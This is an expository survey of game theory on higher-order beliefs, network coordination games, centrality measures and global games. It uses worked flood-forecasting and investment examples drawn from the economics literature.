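The averaging formula holds even when agents have private signals and disagree about what the signals mean for the state, as long as they have a common prior over which signals people receive. In *Higher-Order Expectations*, Golub and Morris (2017) show that the effects of the network and of beliefs separate in this way exactly when each agent can be assigned a prior, compatible with her present beliefs, such that all these priors agree about every agent's expectations and expectations of expectations. The priors may still differ about the state itself.

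The result for common priors builds on a theorem from Samet's *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors* (1998). Samet imagined asking Eve what return she expects on IBM stock, then asking Adam what he expects Eve's answer to be, then asking Eve what she expects Adam to have said, and so on. A second sequence starts with Adam. If there are finitely many states and nobody rules out the true one, both sequences converge, and their limits are common knowledge. The two limits agree for every stock exactly when Adam and Eve's beliefs could have come from a common prior, and the shared limit is then the return expected under that prior. In principle, one can therefore test for a common prior from people's current beliefs alone.

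*Iterated expectations, compact spaces, and common priors* (Hellman, 2011) extends the theorem to infinite sets of states that are compact, which roughly means that they are bounded and have no missing edges. It uses running averages of the expectations instead of the expectations themselves. *Notes on Iterated Expectations* (Morris, 2002) gives cases in which the sequence fails to converge. In one, Ann is certain that Bob's signal matches hers, while Bob is certain that hers is the opposite of his, so the expectations alternate forever. In another, the two have a common prior, but its total weight, spread over infinitely many states, is infinite.

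The uniform prior on the river is also of that kind. Private evidence loses its influence as r approaches 1 only if the agents share some other information. Here they share the bulletin, and their higher-order expectations converge to its figure. Without it, Ines would expect 440 at every order, and her gauge would keep its full influence however close r came to 1.

### When optimism spreads

Without a common prior, the consensus can be far from anything the agents expected beforehand. Golub and Morris consider agents who are slightly optimistic about one another's views. Suppose every agent whose estimate is below some high level f expects the average estimate among the people she wants to match to exceed her own by at least δ. An agent at or above f may expect that average to be lower than her own estimate, but by no more than ε. If the state cannot be negative, the consensus expectation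 is then at least f/(1 + ε/δ). With f = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.005, it is at least about 0.82, even if most agents think the state is probably 0. If ε is zero, the consensus is at least f, which can be the highest estimate that any signal produces.

In the proof, the estimates that the token visits neither rise nor fall on average in the long run, so its expected rises from estimates below f must balance its expected falls from estimates at or above f. Each expected rise is at least δ, and each expected fall is at most ε. If ε is a tenth of δ, the token must therefore spend at least ten-elevenths of its time at or above f.

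The condition is hardest to meet for the most optimistic agents. In the sensor example, Ines expects Tom's estimate to be 0.10 above hers after a 0, but 0.20 below hers after a 1. With δ and ε at those values and f at 0.79, the formula guarantees only 0.27, which is less than the prior. For Bayesian agents with a common prior, the guarantee can never exceed the prior expectation, because their consensus cannot move away from it. Optimism can raise the consensus above that level only if agents hold beliefs about one another that no common prior could produce.

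Golub and Morris also describe a ring of agents, each of whom is sure that her left-hand neighbour is a step more optimistic than she is and her right-hand neighbour a step less, except where views are already as extreme as they can be. The consensus is the highest possible expectation if everyone wants to match the neighbour on the left and the lowest if everyone wants to match the neighbour on the right, even though the agents' beliefs about the state are the same in both cases.

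### When the least-informed agent decides

Agents can also have different priors about the state while agreeing on how reliable every sensor is. Suppose Ines's prior probability of a flood is 0.3 and her sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, while Tom's prior is 0.6 and his sensor is right 99.99 per cent of the time. If both sensors show 1, Ines believes the probability of a flood is 0.977, and Tom is nearly certain of one. Yet as r approaches 1, both publish about 0.303, almost exactly Ines's prior. Tom's prior has almost no influence, even though he is much better informed.

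Golub and Morris call this the "tyranny of the least-informed". Tom's sensor is so good that replacing his prior of 0.6 with Ines's 0.3 would barely change his beliefs after he reads it. The two would then share a prior of 0.3, and the consensus would be 0.3. If Ines adopted Tom's prior instead, her beliefs would change about a hundred times as much. Ines's sensor reading is as private as Tom's, so she does not prevail by having public evidence.

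The general result requires that everyone puts some weight on matching everyone else and that the sensors' errors are independent. Each of the least-informed agent's signals must also have probability at least δ in every state, and the others' signals must be wrong with probability at most ε. The distance between the consensus and the least-informed agent's prior expectation is then at most a constant times ε/δ. The constant can be very large: for Ines and Tom, the bound is about 14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the actual distance is 0.003. The theorem therefore establishes the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to its size. Golub and Morris add that in sparser networks ε may have to be much smaller still relative to δ.

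### How much the high orders matter

All three results describe the limit as r approaches 1, and they may be poor approximations unless r is very close to 1. When both sensors in the last example show 1, Ines and Tom publish 0.86 and 0.87 at r = 0.9, and both publish about 0.51 at r = 0.99. Ines's prior has little effect at first because the sensors are so accurate that each forecaster is confident the other saw the same thing. The expectations therefore move towards the limit very slowly from one order to the next.

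*Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2002) gives a general bound on how much higher-order beliefs can affect an agent's action. Suppose that an agent's best reply never moves by more than b times the change in what she expects from others, with b below 1. Then two versions of an agent with the same beliefs up to order k choose actions that differ by at most b^k times the widest gap between any equilibrium actions. In the matching game, b equals r. If actions lie between 0 and 1, the first 7 orders of belief determine the action to within 0.01 when r is 0.5, the first 44 when r is 0.9, and the first 459 when r is 0.99.

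The bound also covers strategic substitutes. In one of their examples, two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of θ minus their total output. A firm's best output is half the demand it expects minus half the output it expects from its rival, which leads to

q_i = ½E_i[θ] − ¼E_iE_j[θ] + ⅛E_iE_jE_i[θ] − …

The signs alternate because a firm that thinks its rival is optimistic about demand expects the rival to produce more, and so produces less itself. If its second-order expectation rises from 100 to 120 and nothing else changes, it produces 5 units less. Each further order still has half the influence of the one before it.

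If b is above 1, each further order of beliefs can matter more than the last, and a small mistake about beliefs that nobody can observe may ruin a prediction. High orders must also matter when several actions survive elimination. This can happen in coordination games with yes-or-no choices, which the theory of global games addresses. Weinstein and Yildiz find such sensitivity disturbing because it is hard to believe that anyone could know another person's high-order beliefs with any precision.

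Their bound is consistent with the limit results because, as Golub and Morris point out, those results concern a sequence of games with r rising towards 1, whereas the bound applies to a single game with r fixed. The limit results are therefore most relevant where the wish to agree far outweighs everything else, or where a security changes hands very many times before it pays out.

At moderate values of r, it may even be impossible to tell from a group's behaviour whether its members have a common prior. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, considered finite models in which agents have different priors but agree on which states are possible. He showed that, for any such model and any finite order, there is a model with a common prior in which the agents have the same beliefs up to that order. Samet's test therefore needs the whole infinite sequence of questions.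 Together with the bound of Weinstein and Yildiz, Lipman's result implies that a model with a common prior can reproduce the agents' behaviour on any one night as closely as one likes. An observer would have to watch them over many nights, with different signals, to find out whether they started from the same beliefs.

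## Matching particular neighbours in a network

In the population game, everyone wants to match the same average. A securities dealer, though, mainly needs to stay close to the few dealers she trades with, and they may not care about staying close to her. Murayama covers such cases by giving each agent a separate coordination weight for every other agent. The weight g_ij is the share of agent i's payoff that depends on matching agent j, and it can differ from g_ji. The *interaction network*, G, is the table of all these weights, with a row and a column for each agent.

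Adding up agent i's row gives her *out-degree*, d_i, which measures how much she wants to coordinate overall. Adding up her column gives her *in-degree*, which measures how much others want to match her. The rest of her payoff, 1 − d_i, depends on accuracy:

u_i = −(1 − d_i)(a_i − θ)² − Σ_j g_ij(a_i − a_j)²

Each agent still sees a private signal and the public one, and all private signals are equally precise.

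### The weight on the public signal

Setting the slope of the expected payoff to zero gives agent i's best reply:

a_i = (1 − d_i)E_i[θ] + Σ_j g_ij E_i[a_j]

Matching coefficients works here too, except that each agent needs her own coefficient. Suppose agent j uses the rule a_j = b_j y + (1 − b_j)x_j. Agent i's best guess of x_j is her best estimate of the state, so she expects j to choose b_j y + (1 − b_j)E_i[θ]. Her own estimate puts a weight of 1 − γ on the public signal. Substituting both into her best reply and collecting the terms in y gives

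b_i = (1 − γ) + γ Σ_j g_ij b_j

The first part is the weight that accuracy alone would call for. The second part grows with the weight that her neighbours give the public signal. There is one such equation for each agent, and in matrix form they are

(I − γG)b = (1 − γ)1

where I is the identity matrix, b lists the agents' weights and 1 is a list of ones. The solution is

b_i = (1 − γ)c_i, with c = (I − γG)⁻¹1

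The number c_i is agent i's *Katz-Bonacich centrality*. Here it multiplies the weight an agent gives the public signal, so an agent with a centrality of 3 gives it three times the weight she would if she cared only about accuracy. An agent with no wish to coordinate has a centrality of 1.

If every out-degree equals r, every centrality is 1/(1 − rγ), and b_i is (1 − γ)/(1 − rγ), as in the population game. How each agent divides r among the others makes no difference. For example, twenty forecasters in a ring, each matching only the next one, use the bulletin in the same way as twenty who all match the group's average. The network changes the rule only when some agents want to coordinate more than others.

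### Ann, Bob and Carol

Murayama's main example is a team of three. Bob and Carol know each other well, and each puts a weight of 0.95 on matching the other. Ann is new and puts a weight of 0.2 on matching Bob. Neither Bob nor Carol cares about matching Ann. Private signals are 19 times as precise as the public one, so γ is 0.95.

Bob's and Carol's weights on the public signal both solve b = 0.05 + 0.9025b, so each is about 0.51. Ann's weight is 0.05 + 0.19 × 0.51, or about 0.15. Without coordination motives, all three weights would be 0.05.

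Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are forecasting the river's crest. The bulletin gives 400 centimetres, and all three gauges read 440. Each forecaster estimates the crest at 438, but Ann publishes 434, while Bob and Carol publish about 419.5.

Ann's weak wish to match Bob triples the weight she puts on the bulletin. If Bob cared only about accuracy, her weight would be 0.06, so about nine-tenths of the increase comes from Bob's wish to match Carol, whom Ann has no wish to match.

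Bob's in-degree, the number of people who want to match him, does not appear in his equation, so he would use the same rule even if a hundred newcomers wanted to match him. His in-degree does matter for the group's welfare, because it determines how many people his choice affects.

Murayama also replaces Carol's public signal with another private one of equal precision. All three know as much about the state as before, but Bob and Carol now have no evidence in common, so Bob expects Carol's action to equal his own best estimate. His weight on the public signal falls from 0.51 to 0.05, and Ann's falls from 0.15 to 0.06.

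### Counting chains of motives

Expanding the inverse matrix as a series shows what centrality measures:

c_i = 1 + γ Σ_j g_ij + γ² Σ_j Σ_k g_ij g_jk + …

Each product of weights is the strength of a chain of coordination motives. Ann wants to match Bob and Bob wants to match Carol, which makes a two-link chain with strength 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.19. The factor γ² discounts this to about 0.17. A chain can include the same person more than once, as in Bob to Carol to Bob, so even two people can form infinitely many chains. Bob's series begins 1 + 0.90 + 0.81 + 0.74 and adds up to about 10.3, nearly half of which comes from chains of seven or more links.

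The discount factor is γ because each link adds one order of expectation. To match Bob, Ann must guess both his estimate of the crest and his guess of Carol's estimate. As in the population game, each order multiplies the weight on Ann's own gauge by γ, so order k moves a further (1 − γ)γ^(k−1) of the weight to the bulletin. Multiplying each of these amounts by the total strength of the chains with k − 1 links and summing over k gives (1 − γ)c_i.

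More precise private signals raise everyone's centrality, but they also lower the base weight, 1 − γ. The second effect is always larger, so everyone puts less weight on the public signal. If the two signals were equally precise, Bob's centrality would be only 1.9, but his weight on the public signal would be 0.95.

### Why out-degrees below 1 are enough

Murayama assumes that every out-degree is below 1, which means everyone cares at least a little about accuracy. Each added link then multiplies the total strength of the chains that start at an agent by at most the largest out-degree. The terms of the series therefore shrink at least geometrically, so their sum is finite. The sum is also less than 1/(1 − γ), which keeps each agent's weight on the public signal between 0 and 1.

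The assumption is less restrictive than it may seem. In another version of the game, Murayama gives agent i a weight of 1 − r_i on accuracy and r_i g_ij on each neighbour j, and lets the link strengths g_ij add up to any amount. Dividing each weight by the total gives coordination weights that always sum to less than 1. For example, if r_i is one half and every link has strength 1, an agent with one neighbour puts half her weight on matching that neighbour. An agent with three neighbours puts a quarter on each, or three-quarters in all. Adding neighbours reduces the weight on each existing neighbour and on accuracy.

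When nobody cares about accuracy, many conventions are possible. Murayama proves that when out-degrees are below 1, there is only one equilibrium in linear rules. The proof first shows that each agent's weights on her two signals must add up to one, and then that only one set of weights solves the equations. It does not rule out equilibria with nonlinear rules. Golub and Morris's elimination argument rules them out on any network, but only if actions stay within fixed limits.

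### Effort games with complete information

Katz proposed an early version of the centrality measure in 1953, as an index of status, and Bonacich developed it in 1987 as an index of influence or power. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, linked it to equilibrium behaviour. Their players choose how much effort to make, and effort by one player can raise the return on effort by her neighbours. In the simplest case, player i's best effort is

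x_i = 1 + λ Σ_j g_ij x_j

and her equilibrium effort is her Katz-Bonacich centrality, with λ as the discount factor.

The players in the effort game know everything, including the whole network. If the agents in Murayama's matching game also knew everything, they would all choose θ, and the network would have no effect. Centrality determines how much effort a player makes in the effort game and which evidence she relies on in the matching game, where the discount factor depends on the precision of the signals.

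Efforts can also escalate in effort games. Two linked players each make an effort of 2 when λ is 0.5 and 10 when λ is 0.9. At λ = 1 or above there is no equilibrium, because each player would respond to any effort by the other with a still higher one. Ballester and colleagues rule this out by requiring λ to be small relative to the network's density, measured by its largest eigenvalue. In the matching game, actions cannot escalate because each agent's action is an average of the state and the actions she expects from others.

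Adding a link between two players raises total effort in the game of Ballester and colleagues, but it may not when players try to match an average. Rapanos, Sommer and Zenou (2019), in *Imperfect Information, Social Norms, and Beliefs in Networks*, study offenders who lose utility when their criminal effort differs from the average of their peers. The offenders know the network but are unsure of the benefits and costs of crime. If one of them gains a new peer who commits less crime than the average of her existing peers, her expected effort falls.

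### One matrix for all players and signals

Murayama's solution depends on normal signals and on weights that everyone knows. In *Quadratic Games*, Lambert, Martini and Ostrovsky (2018) solve a much wider class of games with quadratic payoffs. In their first result, players share a common prior and each has finitely many possible signals, which may be correlated in any way across players. The payoff weights may also depend on the signals, so players can be uncertain how much others care about matching.

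With finitely many signals, a strategy is simply a list of actions, one for each signal, and there is no need to assume a linear rule. Lambert and colleagues stack the lists of all players into one long list, a. Each entry belongs to a player and a signal, such as "Ines after a 1", and must satisfy one equation, which sets the slope of that player's expected payoff to zero. Together the equations are

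Φa + g = 0

The list g contains the part of each slope that does not depend on anyone's action, and is unrelated to the network weights g_ij. The matrix Φ contains the rest, with a row and a column for each player-signal pair.

The entry in the row for Ines after a 1 and the column for Tom after a 0 is the average amount by which a unit increase in Tom's action raises Ines's marginal payoff when those are their signals, multiplied by the probability she assigns to Tom having seen a 0 given that she has seen a 1. Entries on the diagonal show how a player's marginal payoff changes as that player's own action rises. They must be negative, or the player would have no best action. An entry that pairs two different signals of the same player is zero, because the player never sees both. If players choose several numbers at once, each entry becomes a small matrix, or block.

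In the earlier flood example with r at one half, when Ines's sensor shows 1, she thinks Tom's also shows 1 with probability 0.74. The corresponding entry is half of that, 0.37. Dividing every equation by 2 gives the full matrix below.

| Φ | Ines after 1 | Ines after 0 | Tom after 1 | Tom after 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines after 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Ines after 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
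| Tom after 1 | 0.37 | 0.13 | −1 | 0 |
| Tom after 0 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0 | −1 |

The entries of g are half of each forecaster's estimate, or 0.40 after a 1 and 0.02 after a 0. If Φ is invertible, the only solution is

a = −Φ⁻¹g

In this example, both forecasters publish 0.65 after seeing a 1 and 0.12 after seeing a 0. Adding up their expectations of every order gave the same figures.

Lambert and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium if and only if Φ is invertible. If Φ is singular, there are either infinitely many equilibria or none. Both can happen at r = 1, when the forecasters stop caring about accuracy. Each row of Φ then adds up to zero, so raising every action by the same amount does not affect whether the equations hold. g is also zero, so every convention is an equilibrium. If each forecaster instead wants her figure to be exactly 0.1 above the other's, Φ is unchanged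 but g is no longer zero, and no pair of rules can satisfy both.

Singular cases are rare. Multiplying all the interactions between players by a number t makes the determinant of Φ a polynomial in t. This polynomial is not zero at t = 0, where each player faces a separate problem with one best answer, so it has finitely many roots. Φ is therefore invertible for all but finitely many values of t.

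An invertible Φ does not guarantee a sensible equilibrium, though. If two players each want to exert effort equal to 1 plus twice the other's, the only solution is for both to choose −1. This is the unique equilibrium in Lambert and colleagues' model, which allows negative actions, but Ballester and colleagues require effort to be at least zero, so their version has no equilibrium.

When signals can take infinitely many values, as normal signals can, Lambert and colleagues look for linear rules and need a second matrix. Its entries are the interactions between players, each multiplied by how much one player's signal helps to predict the other's. In the matching game with a shared normal prior, this matrix is I − γG up to a constant factor, and the prior mean plays the role of the public signal.

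### When players do not know one another's weights

Lambert and colleagues apply their method to beauty contests in which the coordination weights are random. Each player may have her own target and receive partial information about how much others want to match whom. There is exactly one linear equilibrium, provided that every player gives her own target some weight. They prove this by checking the case in which all targets are zero, which is enough because neither matrix depends on the targets. In that case, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero, because anyone further from zero than the rest would want to move closer. Both matrices are therefore invertible.

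Their worked example has two types of player, one with a high coordination weight and the other with a low weight. Each player knows her own type but not the others'. Suppose the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, each with probability one half. The forecasters share records instead of a bulletin, and these records point to 400 centimetres and are as precise as a gauge. The table shows what a forecaster publishes if her gauge reads 440.

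| Chance that another forecaster has the same weight | Published at weight 0.9 | Published at weight 0.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 408.0 | 418.7 | 413.3 |
| 0.8 | 405.8 | 418.8 | 412.3 |
| 1 | 403.6 | 418.9 | 411.3 |

In the first row, a forecaster learns nothing about the others' weights from her own, so she responds as if they were all average. The mean figure, 413.3, is what everyone would publish if all weights were one half. As the types become more closely correlated, the mean moves towards the records, because forecasters with a high weight increasingly expect others to stay near the records and respond strongly to that. Those with a low weight expect others to follow their gauges more, but they barely respond. An analyst who replaced the random weights with their average would therefore overestimate how much the group relies on its gauges.

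de Martí Beltran and Zenou (2015), in *Network games with incomplete information*, study an effort game in which players know the network but only partly know the reward for effort or the strength of the interactions. They find a single equilibrium in which each player's effort is a weighted combination of several Katz-Bonacich centralities. The flood sensors help to explain why there are several. Suppose players use such sensors to estimate an unknown reward. Everyone knows the average reward, so its effect on effort travels along chains with the usual discount, λ. The effect of a player's own reading weakens further at each link, because her reading is an imperfect guide to her neighbour's. For sensors that are right 90 per cent of the time, its discount factor is about 0.6λ. Each player's effort therefore combines two centralities, one for each discount factor.

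### Knowing one's neighbours but not theirs

In the three-agent example, Ann has to know how much Bob wants to match Carol. Suppose instead that only Bob and Carol know whether they are a close pair, with weights of 0.95 on each other, or strangers, with weights of zero, and that Ann thinks the two cases equally likely. Because her best reply is linear, she needs only the expected value of Bob's weight on the public signal, which is 0.28. Her own weight on the signal is then 0.10, halfway between the 0.15 she would choose if she knew they were close and the 0.06 she would choose if she knew they were strangers.

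Ann could not find this figure by averaging the network first. If Bob and Carol put the average weight of 0.475 on each other, Bob would give the public signal a weight of only 0.09 and Ann would give it 0.07. Centrality rises more steeply as a link gets stronger, so the possibility that Bob and Carol are closely linked has a disproportionate effect on Ann's choice.

Bob and Carol may be uncertain as well. Suppose each of their weights is independently either 0.95 or zero, with equal probability. If both of them see both weights, Bob's weight on the public signal averages 0.18. If each sees only their own, it averages 0.09.

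Breza, Chandrasekhar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2018), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees?*, prove a general result of this kind for the effort game of Ballester and colleagues. They draw every link's strength independently and show that average effort is always lower when players see only the strengths of their own links than when they see the whole network. The gap comes from chains that use the same link more than once, such as Bob to Carol to Bob to Carol. When everyone knows the network, a strong link reinforces itself along these chains. When players see only their own links, they rely on averages for the later steps. If a weight is equally likely to be 0.95 or zero, the average of its square is 0.45, but the square of its average is 0.23.

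A researcher who assumes that players know the whole network may therefore misjudge how strongly they influence one another. Breza and colleagues also tested that assumption in 75 villages in Karnataka, India, where they had already mapped almost all the social, financial and advice links between households. They asked 4,554 villagers whether particular pairs of households were linked. The villagers could not say in 46 per cent of cases, and when they answered, they were right only 37 per cent of the time. They tended to believe that links existed where there were none. A "don't know" answer was about 12 percentage points more likely with each extra step in the network between the villager and the pair. The survey measured knowledge of friendships, loans and advice, but not of coordination weights, which may be even harder to observe.

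In the model of Breza and colleagues, a player learns nothing about the rest of the network from their own links. Chaudhuri, Sarangi and Tzavellas (2023), in *Games Under Network Uncertainty*, drop that assumption. Their players start with a common prior over whole networks, see who their own neighbours are, and update their beliefs about everyone else's links. Each possible set of neighbours acts as a signal, and the resulting matrix over players and neighbour sets resembles Φ. The equilibrium is unique if the strength of interaction, λ, is below 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of players.

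When there are three players and all eight possible networks are equally likely, a player who sees a single link doesn't know whether her neighbour has a second one. With λ at 0.3, she would make an effort of 1.43 if everyone knew that her neighbour had no other link, and 1.59 if everyone knew that he did. Under uncertainty she chooses 1.55, more than the average of the two. If her neighbour has no other link, he doesn't know whether she has one, and he works harder because she might. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that a player therefore has to estimate what her neighbours believe about their neighbours, and so on along every chain, rather than just her own centrality.

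Knowing the whole network may not help a player much if others don't know it. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider networks with a core, whose members are linked to everyone, and a periphery, whose members are linked only to the core. If players know that the network has this form, a peripheral player can work out the whole network from her own links, because her neighbours are exactly the core. A core player is linked to everyone, so she cannot tell which of her neighbours are also in the core. Core players work harder than they would if they knew the whole network, provided that all such networks are equally likely, there are at least seven players, and the core contains no more than half of them. A peripheral player knows that core players are misjudging the network, but she works harder too because her best reply depends on what they do.

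In large populations, players may need to know much less. In *Graphon games*, Parise and Ozdaglar (2018) suppose that a random process creates the links. For example, pupils from the same community might befriend each other with probability 0.8, and pupils from different communities with probability 0.1. In their simulations, groups of 16 pupils produce varied patterns of effort, but with 250 pupils, effort depends almost entirely on a pupil's community. Parise and Ozdaglar prove that players who know only the random process can come close to their best replies by using the equilibrium of an infinitely large population. Each player responds to an average over many others, so random differences in who is linked to whom largely cancel out. They would not cancel out for Ann, because her rule depends on a single link to Bob.

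## Yes-or-no actions and the problem of several equilibria

In the games so far, an agent can compromise between following her evidence and matching her neighbours by choosing a number in between. Many decisions don't allow a compromise. A depositor either withdraws her savings or leaves them in the bank, and a protester either goes out or stays at home. Often such an action is worthwhile only if enough others take it too.

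Suppose Ines and Tom are each deciding whether to put money into a joint forecasting business. If both invest, each makes a profit of θ. If only one invests, that person makes θ − 1. Anyone who stays out makes nothing.

| Payoff to Ines | Tom invests | Tom stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Ines invests | θ | θ − 1 |
| Ines stays out | 0 | 0 |

If both players know that θ is above 1, each invests regardless of what the other does, and if both know it is below 0, each stays out. If they know it is between 0 and 1, each does best by matching the other, so there are two equilibria in pure strategies, one where both invest and one where both stay out.

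Vasconcelos and Touri (2025), in *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations*, show that if the payoff from joining rises with the number of agents who join, only "everyone joins" and "no one joins" can be pure equilibria, however many agents there are. If only some agents joined and were content with that choice, an outsider who joined them would get a higher payoff than they currently do, because the group would be one larger. She would therefore prefer to join.

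Quadratic losses rule out several equilibria because a change in what Ines expects Tom to do moves her own best action by only a fraction r of that change. When the choice is yes or no, a small change in her expectation can switch her action entirely. If θ is 0.5 and she raises the probability that Tom will invest from 49 to 51 per cent, her best action switches from staying out to investing.

### Eliminating choices from both ends

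Now suppose that neither player knows θ. Each sees only a private signal, x_i = θ + ε_i, where the noise ε_i has standard deviation σ. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, called this kind of model a *global game*, in which chance picks one game from a class and each player observes it with some noise. The investment example is theirs, and Morris and Shin (2000) work through it in full in *Global Games*. The investment game with private signals has a single equilibrium, however small the noise is.

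Suppose σ = 0.1. If Ines's signal is below 0, she expects θ to be below 0 and stays out. Tom does the same. If her signal is 0.1, her beliefs about Tom's signal are centred on 0.1 with a standard deviation of √2σ, or about 0.14, because both signals contain errors. She therefore sees a 24 per cent chance that his signal is below 0 and he stays out. Even if he invests in every other case, her expected payoff from investing is 0.1 − 0.24, or −0.14, so she stays out too.

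The same reasoning eliminates investing at every signal below 0.15. Once each player knows that the other stays out below 0.15, neither invests below 0.25, and further rounds raise the limit to 0.31 and 0.36. Likewise, a player with a signal above 1 always invests, so the other should invest at any signal above 0.85, and further rounds lower this limit to 0.75, 0.69 and 0.64. The two limits converge to ½, so the only strategy that survives is to invest at signals above ½ and stay out at signals below it.

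A rule of this form is a *threshold strategy*. If Tom invests whenever his signal exceeds k, Ines's expected payoff from investing at signal x is

x − Φ((k − x)/(√2σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Each round of elimination finds the x that makes this expression zero, given the k from the round before. The process can come to rest only where x equals k. There Tom's signal is equally likely to be above or below hers, so Φ is one half and the threshold is one half as well.

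With smaller errors, the elimination takes more steps but ends at the same point. At σ = 0.01, the first step raises the cutoff from 0 to only 0.027. A player with a signal of 0.4 is practically certain that θ is positive, that Tom knows this, and that he knows she knows it. She still stays out, because a long enough chain of beliefs about beliefs leads to a player whose signal is below 0.

Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two players and two actions, elimination leads the players to the *risk-dominant* equilibrium as the noise vanishes, a concept due to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a symmetric game, an action is risk-dominant if it is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action.

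### A shortcut, and what it costs

Morris and Shin extend the example to a large population in which an investor earns θ − 1 + l, where l is the share of the others who invest. The threshold is still ½. A player can find it without reasoning about beliefs by estimating θ from her signal, assuming that every value of l between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and choosing the action with the higher average payoff.

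The shortcut works because a player who knows nothing about θ beforehand cannot tell from her signal where she ranks in the population. A player exactly at the threshold therefore considers all values of l equally likely. This belief would be wrong for a player further from the threshold, but it would still lead her to the right action.

The rule also covers other payoffs, as long as joining becomes more attractive when θ or l rises. If the business earns the extra 1 only when at least 80 per cent of the population invests, a player who thinks all values of l are equally likely gives that a probability of 0.2, and the threshold rises to 0.8.

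Everyone would gain from investing together whenever θ is above 0, but the players do so only when θ is above ½. At θ = 0.4 with very precise signals, each player gives up a profit of 0.4 that all of them know they could earn by investing together.

Letting players talk before they act may help. Morris and Shin add a small payoff δ that each player receives when the other invests, whether or not she invests herself. If δ is zero or negative, neither player gains by misleading the other into investing, and in one equilibrium both announce their signals truthfully and invest whenever that is best for the pair. If δ is positive, each wants the other to invest even when she does not plan to invest herself, so no equilibrium has both honest announcements and the efficient outcome.

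### A small change can flip the group

In the river game, raising the coordination weight from 0.5 to 0.6 moves Ines's figure from 413.3 to 411.4. A similar change here is to raise s, the amount an investor loses by investing alone, which has been 1 so far. The threshold is s/2. Suppose the true state is 0.6 and signals have a standard error of 0.01. Raising s from 1.1 to 1.3 moves the threshold from 0.55 to 0.65, and practically everyone investing becomes practically no one investing.

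The threshold has risen smoothly from 0.55 to 0.65, but nearly all the signals lie close to 0.6, so nearly everyone switches from investing to not investing. With noisier signals the change is more gradual. At σ = 0.1, the share who invest falls from 69 to 31 per cent.

### When a public signal brings several equilibria back

Suppose the players also see a public signal, y. Each combines it with her private signal into a best estimate of θ, and invests if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Morris and Shin show that there is only one equilibrium if the public signal is imprecise enough. In terms of precisions, and with s = 1, the condition is

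(τ_y²/τ_x) × (τ_x + τ_y)/(2τ_x + τ_y) ≤ 2π

The second factor always lies between ½ and 1, so the square of the public precision divided by the private precision largely determines the size of the left side. When the left side exceeds 2π, some values of y produce several equilibria.

Several equilibria are possible even when the public signal is less precise than the private ones. If private signals have a standard error of 0.1, the public signal's standard error only has to fall below about 0.17. If the private standard error is 0.01, the public one has to fall below about 0.053, where the public signal has about 1/28 of a private signal's precision.

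Suppose the private error is 0.1, the public error is 0.156, and the public signal is 0.5. Investing when one's estimate of θ is above a threshold is then an equilibrium rule for thresholds of 0.11, 0.50 and 0.89. A player who estimates θ at 0.3 should invest under the first rule and stay out under the other two, but she cannot tell from her evidence which rule the others are following. Everyone knows the public signal is 0.5, so a player with a lower estimate expects the others to be more optimistic than she is, which makes a low threshold self-fulfilling. Likewise, a high threshold is self-fulfilling because a player with an estimate above 0.5 expects the others to be less optimistic.

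Even when there is only one equilibrium, the public signal can have an outsized effect. With a private error of 0.1 and a public error of 0.2, the public signal gets a fifth of the weight in each player's estimate. If it reads 0.4 instead of 0.5, estimates fall by 0.02, but the estimate a player needs to invest rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The private signal needed rises from 0.50 to about 0.82. Morris and Shin call this amplification the *publicity multiplier*. They cite a study by Michael Chwe, who found that companies pay more per viewer to advertise to large audiences when they sell goods that people prefer to buy if others do.

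A stronger need to coordinate can make several equilibria possible, because the left side of the condition grows with s². With errors of 0.1 and 0.2, there is one equilibrium when s is 1, but several become possible once s exceeds about 1.35.

Researchers disagree about how often real groups face conditions that produce only one equilibrium. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* sets out the objection that economic interactions generate public information, especially through market prices, and that people might use it to coordinate. If so, the selection of a single equilibrium depends on leaving out public information that most markets generate.

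### Signals that some agents share

Some signals are seen by only part of the group, which places them between private and public signals. *Coordination with Local Information* (Dahleh, Tahbaz-Salehi and colleagues, 2016) studies these in a similar game. The state in that game is an obstacle to joining instead of a profit, which only reverses the direction of the thresholds.

Suppose Ann has a private signal, while Bob and Carol both see a second signal that she does not. An investor earns θ − 1 plus the share of the other two who invest. As the errors in the signals shrink towards zero, all three can switch to investing at any common threshold between ⅓ and ⅔. At a threshold of ⅓, Ann is indifferent if she expects Bob and Carol to invest with probability ⅔. Because the errors are symmetric, Bob at his own threshold then expects Ann to invest with probability ⅓. If he also expects Carol to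 invest, the expected share of the others investing is ⅔, and he breaks even. Below ⅓ he would lose money even if Carol invested.

Dahleh and colleagues prove that several equilibria exist whenever some set of agents meets two conditions. Their information must be nested, meaning that the agents can be ordered so that each sees everything the one before her sees. They must also share no signal with anyone outside the set.

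An example with two agents shows why nesting matters. If Bob sees one signal and Carol sees that signal and another, Carol can predict exactly what Bob will do, so she does best to copy him whenever her estimate of θ is between 0 and 1. Bob knows that she will probably copy him, so he can use any threshold in a wide range, which runs from about 0.09 to 0.91 when the errors are 0.1.

Sharing signals with outsiders can eliminate all but one equilibrium. If Ann sees only the second of Carol's two signals, Carol can predict both Ann and Bob, but they cannot predict each other, and only one equilibrium is left. If Dan joins them and sees the same signal as Ann, several equilibria return, because Ann and Dan can rely on each other. This larger group does not satisfy the two conditions, so the conditions are sufficient for several equilibria but not necessary. A shared signal between every pair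 does not guarantee several equilibria. If three agents see two signals each and every pair shares exactly one, there is a single equilibrium when the noise is large enough.

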